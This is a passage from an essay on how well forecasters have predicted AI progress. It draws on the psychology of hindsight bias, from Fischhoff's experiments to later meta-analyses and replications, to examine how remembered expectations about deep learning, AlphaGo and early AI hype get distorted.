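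The wording also caused a problem in the panel's first results. The institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI in 2030. A critic replying to *Introducing LEAP* objected that the announcement presented the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute changed its report to match the question.

Trend extrapolation has worked better for predicting how well AI systems forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute scores AI systems and superforecasters on the same questions about future events. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range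 from December 2025 to January 2028. By mid-2026, it judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that models had probably caught up.

### Where forecasters were too fast

Forecasters have also overestimated some kinds of progress. The 2016 panel expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by 2021, and AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022. In June 2023, Alexander judged that neither had happened. Steinhardt's forecasters were too optimistic about altered images, the only one of their four tests that measured whether a system is hard to fool. The AI Digest group expected scores on a software repair test to be higher than they were. Some of its members reasoned that companies train their models specifically for that test and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI finds these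 arguments sensible and suspects that the shortfall may have been due to chance.

The broadest evidence of excessive optimism comes from a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) took 69 questions with clear answers and checked where each result fell within the range of outcomes that forecasters had predicted. If forecasts are unbiased, about half the results should fall above the middle of the range, and about a tenth should fall in each tenth of it.

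Prieto found no significant bias over the 69 questions as a whole. But forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' share prices. When they were too optimistic, the result was often in the lowest tenth of their predicted range.

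Prieto doubts that all these measures are very informative about AI. One question concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends partly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. Two years later, the AI Digest group underestimated revenue, so forecasters do not always overestimate AI's economic effects.

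Forecasts on Metaculus have also moved in both directions. Alexander describes a question about when a single AI would pass a set of tests that included a college entrance exam, a video game and a Turing test. The forecast started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. It fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google described its PaLM model. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed it, which suggests that these forecasters, unlike Grace's respondents, had already adjusted to rapid progress in language models.

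People who volunteer public predictions about AI more often overestimate the pace of progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, found that most had overestimated what AI would be able to do. Its author warns that people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to publish a prediction. This bias affects Grace's surveys less because her team chose whom to ask.

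## Hindsight bias and other errors in remembering what was expected

Surveys and contests record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Many other claims about what people expected of deep learning depend on memory, including Aaronson's account of how wrong he had been. Knowing the outcome distorts such memories, an effect that psychologists call hindsight bias and have studied for fifty years. Once people know what happened, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, or that they had predicted it themselves.

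### The Gurkha war and Nixon's journeys

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first direct test in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of that paper, describes how 100 students in Jerusalem read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage described advantages on each side, and the students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group of 20 read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three groups received false information.

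| Outcome | Probability given by students told nothing | Probability given by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and three other events, which gave him 24 comparisons. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. False outcomes had this effect as well as true ones, so the students were not simply recognising the real history.

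The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Histories of deep learning may have the same problem. Graphics cards and large sets of labelled photographs now look like the decisive facts of 2010, but a researcher at the time also knew that support vector machines were winning the contests.

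In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Being told the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how others who had not learned the outcome would answer, and the increase was 8.7 points. People therefore overestimate how well they and others could have predicted an outcome.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested memory more directly. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to several months later, they unexpectedly asked 119 of them to recall their estimates, and then to say which events they believed had happened.

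About three-quarters of the students (67% after two weeks and 84% after several months) mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. According to a line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, a student who had given an event a 20% chance would remember giving it about 61% if it then seemed to have happened (54 + 0.37 × 20). The bias was much weaker for events that had not happened. Only 57% of students mostly remembered giving those events lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

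The students also forgot how often events had surprised them. They believed that about a tenth of the outcomes they had called impossible had occurred. Yet very few of the outcomes they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had occurred. Experts may hide surprise as well as forget it. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence retells the Nixon study and remarks that intelligence analysts seldom look, or let themselves look, very surprised by events.

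### How large the bias is

Averaged over many experiments, hindsight bias is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found that knowing the outcome raised estimates by 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it do, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

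Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events, so the average may overstate the bias for an event like AlphaGo's victory. The earlier review linked expertise to less bias, but the later one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original study have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between foresight and hindsight, with an effect of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. The wider literature leaves little doubt that the bias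 exists, but its size varies too much for a standard correction, such as subtracting ten points from every remembered forecast.

Scientific results can also seem more predictable once they are known. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that people who had learned the result of an experiment were more confident that repeating it would give the same result. FORRT's entry on the study, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, lists a successful replication with 608 participants and an effect size of 0.40.

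### How it could distort this debate

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three forms of the bias:

- **Memory.** Someone who called neural networks "interesting" in 2010 remembers having said that they would win.
- **Inevitability.** Someone thinks that with enough data and fast enough graphics cards, the breakthrough had to happen.
- **Foreseeability.** Someone feels that they personally knew it would happen, whether or not they ever said so.

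Old documents can reveal errors of memory, but a feeling that an event was inevitable is much harder to correct, because nobody can rerun history to see how often it would have turned out differently.

According to Roese and Vohs, an event seems more inevitable when there is a better explanation for it. The rise of deep learning has a very good explanation, which is that labelled photographs, cheap graphics cards and an old algorithm came together in 2012. Roese and Vohs also report the psychologist Robyn Dawes's observation that people accept that many causes could lead to many different futures, but when they look back, they consider only the outcome that occurred and a few of its causes.

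Hindsight bias can make deep learning's success look obvious. Someone who thinks large networks were bound to work will find little that exceeded expectations, and will give the founders too little credit for decades of work on an unpopular idea. Hindsight bias can also make the old doubts look foolish. In 2010 a sceptic could point out that neural networks had already fallen out of favour twice and that standard learning theory gave no reason to trust very large ones. Those arguments were reasonable at the time, even though the conclusion was wrong.

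Hindsight can also make failures look obvious. Driverless cars have taken so long that the deadlines set by Google, Ford and Tesla may seem more reckless now than they did in 2016. In the Nixon study, the students' memories shifted less for events that did not happen, which suggests that hindsight distorts memories of failed predictions less than memories of successful ones.

Self-interest can strengthen or weaken hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of a bad result tend to excuse themselves by saying they couldn't have foreseen it, whereas bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. For example, after Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. By the same logic, a vision researcher who ignored neural networks in 2011 has a motive to call the breakthrough unforeseeable,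 and a spectator has one to call it obvious.

It can be reasonable to change an estimate after learning the outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Four draws, with the ball put back each time, produce two red and two blue. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the chance that the fifth ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the chance of blue on the next draw rises to 4/7, or about 57%, because the fifth draw is new evidence about the mixture. Similarly, the success of large networks is a good reason to think now that they were always likely to work, but it is a mistake to judge people in 2010 as if they already had that evidence.

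### When people exaggerate their surprise

Some psychologists think that a very surprising outcome reverses hindsight bias. Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, reported that people who had experienced something unexpected recalled predictions further from the outcome than hindsight bias would suggest. Mark and Mellor (1994), in *We don′t expect it happened*, doubted this because the participants had rated the quality of products, not the likelihood of events. A product can also seem better or worse merely by contrast with another, and people may rate similar products lower to make their favourite stand out.

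*Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?* (Ofir and Mazursky, 1997) reports three further experiments, which found the usual bias when surprise was low or moderate and a reversal when it was high. Ofir and Mazursky argue that strong surprise reminds people how different the outcome was from what they had known. The reversal is hard to reconcile with Fischhoff's first experiment, in which the least likely outcomes produced the largest hindsight effect. But reading about an unlikely outcome of a war in 1814 is probably much less surprising than watching a computer beat Lee Sedol.

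Roese and Vohs offer a possible way to reconcile these findings. They conclude that surprise increases hindsight bias only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. If so, someone writing a few days after AlphaGo's victory might exaggerate how unlikely it had seemed, but understate it years later, after learning how the program worked.

People can also exaggerate a surprise when they retell it, because a victory that nobody expected makes a better story. This seems to have happened with AlphaGo. DeepMind benefits from such stories, and so do writers who want to persuade readers that AI keeps advancing faster than experts expect.

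### Tasks that stop counting as intelligent

Someone who remembers a forecast perfectly may still change the standard for judging it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes the "AI effect", the tendency to think a task requires intelligence only until machines can do it. Alan Turing expected something similar, since he thought people have little temptation to see intelligence in a machine whose behaviour they can explain and predict.

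Chess is the best-known example. Some early AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought, according to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. Chess lost that status after programs began beating masters by searching through enormous numbers of positions. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that the Turing test has likewise lost its place as the gold standard because language models can effectively pass it. The habit predates AI. Psychologists once gave arithmetic a prominent place in intelligence tests, but *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) reports that they downgraded it after calculating machines became common.

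A recent experiment suggests that reading about AI can change people's standards. Researchers gave half of about 800 people an article about the AI revolution and the other half an article about trees, then asked everyone to rate how essential 20 attributes are to being human, according to Stanford's business school. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. The experiment concerned ideas of human nature rather than intelligence, and it cannot show which ratings were more sensible.

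Changing a test is sometimes justified. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) notes that new tests may reflect a better understanding of intelligence. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing except play chess. It showed that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence, so researchers were right to stop using chess as a test of it.

It is still unfair to score an old forecast by a new standard. Suppose that in 2010 a critic listed ten tasks that a machine could do only if it was intelligent, and that machines have since mastered six. If the critic then decides that those six never required intelligence, deep learning's score falls from six out of ten to zero out of four. Standards can also become easier, as Legg's may have done with "minimal AGI". In both cases, the solution is to check whether machines did the task that the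 forecaster described, and by what date, before arguing about whether it counts as intelligence.

### Famous quotations and past hype

People often dismiss AI forecasts by recalling that researchers have always promised too much. A common example is a 1970 Life magazine article that quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting human-level AI within eight years, though Minsky denied saying this. In the full quotation, the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months its powers would be "incalculable".

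Muehlhauser gives several reasons besides Minsky's denial to distrust the article. Its author, Brad Darrach, misspelled the name of the robot Shakey, his subject, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

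Minsky's own later account is not much more reliable. In an interview published in 1997, he recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that hard work would produce an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, by which time the field had become much more cautious. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That forecast was far too optimistic, and critics who want an example of early hype could use it instead of the disputed one.

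Muehlhauser concludes that the early hype about AI was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. Other prominent researchers were more cautious. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider discussed an Air Force forecast that machines would do little important thinking on their own before 1980. On that forecast, he thought people might have 15 years to work in partnership with computers, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

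These quotations are very weak evidence about deep learning's early advocates, because Minsky, Simon and McCarthy all worked mainly on symbolic AI. Muehlhauser also examined a collection of AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Using such a collection to show that AI researchers always promise too much means generalising from a few small groups.

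### What MIRI expected of Go

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an organisation in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded to study the risks of advanced AI. More than six years after AlphaGo's victory, several people who knew MIRI argued online about how much the win had surprised its researchers. One of them had been in the office that week and remembered no sense of shock. This person said that nobody had predicted the exact event, but that it was just the kind of thing they had been warning about. Another remembered that everyone around MIRI seemed surprised to see it in the 2010s instead of the 2020s or 2030s. When asked, the second person could not remember whether this impression came from a conversation, a written post or a general mood.

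A third participant wrote that AlphaGo had matched MIRI's expectations in some ways but had come earlier than expected, and that its timing had changed the views of Yudkowsky and many of his colleagues. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. His admission is the best evidence in the dispute because it does not flatter him and because a bet requires a commitment in advance. But he wrote it after the event and could speak only for himself.

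All these memories could be accurate. A group may expect AI to advance in sudden jumps and still be surprised by when one happens, and two people in the same office can hear different conversations. Everyone in the argument used words such as "surprised" without giving a probability. If one researcher in 2014 had given a computer a 5% chance of beating the best players within two years, and another had given it 30%, both could honestly say afterwards that the win came earlier than they expected but did not shock them.

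The person who remembered MIRI's surprise also claimed to have foreseen almost every major shift in deep learning by reading large numbers of abstracts, but chose to keep most of those forecasts private, so nobody else can check them. To their credit, the same person admitted to losing a bet on the match with Lee and to improving an old argument with hindsight when retelling it. Even the confused show of hands about Go in 2012 is better evidence of what its audience expected, because it took place before the event.

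### What helps

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which mock jurors decided whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Among jurors who did not know whether a flood had occurred, 24% found the city negligent, compared with 57% of those who knew it had. When jurors who knew about the flood were also told to avoid hindsight bias, the figure was 56%. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct how things looked beforehand might work.

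One way to reduce hindsight bias is to ask how the event could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which doctors learned a patient's symptoms and the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason for each of several possible diagnoses showed less hindsight bias, but still some. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that explaining any plausible alternative helps, not only the opposite result. Roese and Vohs recommend two or three alternatives at most, because people who struggle to think of ten may decide that the real outcome was inevitable. The technique doesn't always work, and Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was, on average, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in those that didn't.

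If Lee Sedol had beaten AlphaGo by four games to one, commentators would have explained that Go depends on intuition, that programs had recently needed a four-stone handicap against professionals, and that a leading programmer had expected the problem to take ten years. All of this was known before the match. If AlexNet had lost in 2012, critics would have said that 1.2 million photographs were too few to set 60 million weights. People could easily have explained either result in both cases, so a neat explanation of what happened is weak evidence that it was predictable.

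Statements dated before the event are a better remedy, because they don't rely on memory. Unpublished documents from before 2012, such as grant applications, referees' reports and private emails, might reveal more about what researchers expected than interviews they gave ten years later. Histories written afterwards are a poor substitute, since psychologists have found hindsight bias even in Wikipedia articles.

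Anyone collecting old forecasts should search for failed ones as hard as for successful ones. Suppose 200 researchers made forecasts in 2010 and ten of them foresaw the boom. Journalists later find nine of those ten but only 19 of the 190 who were wrong, because successful forecasters are proud of their forecasts and their admirers repeat them. Of the 28 forecasts found, nine are correct, or 32%, compared with 5% of all 200. To avoid this, a historian could choose the sample first, such as every speaker at a particular conference in 2010, and then look up what each of them predicted.

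### What the remedies cannot fix

Historians cannot recover expectations that nobody wrote down. Most researchers in 2010 probably never put a probability on deep learning's success, even in private, and asking them now would only produce a new estimate. The surviving statements also come disproportionately from famous people, who had more opportunities to make predictions and more readers to preserve them.

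A dated forecast also cannot show what the right forecast would have been. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who puts the chance of a nuclear war in the 1960s at 7%, or at 98.6%. No war happened, which refutes only an estimate of 100%. Likewise, the success of deep learning does not prove that giving it a 10% chance in 2010 was unreasonable.

People who score old forecasts know how things turned out. In 2014 Hinton expected real reasoning "in the not too distant future", and reasoning models appeared ten years later. Readers in 2014 might have taken his phrase to mean three or four years, but today's readers can easily stretch it to ten and cannot be sure they would have done so before those models existed.
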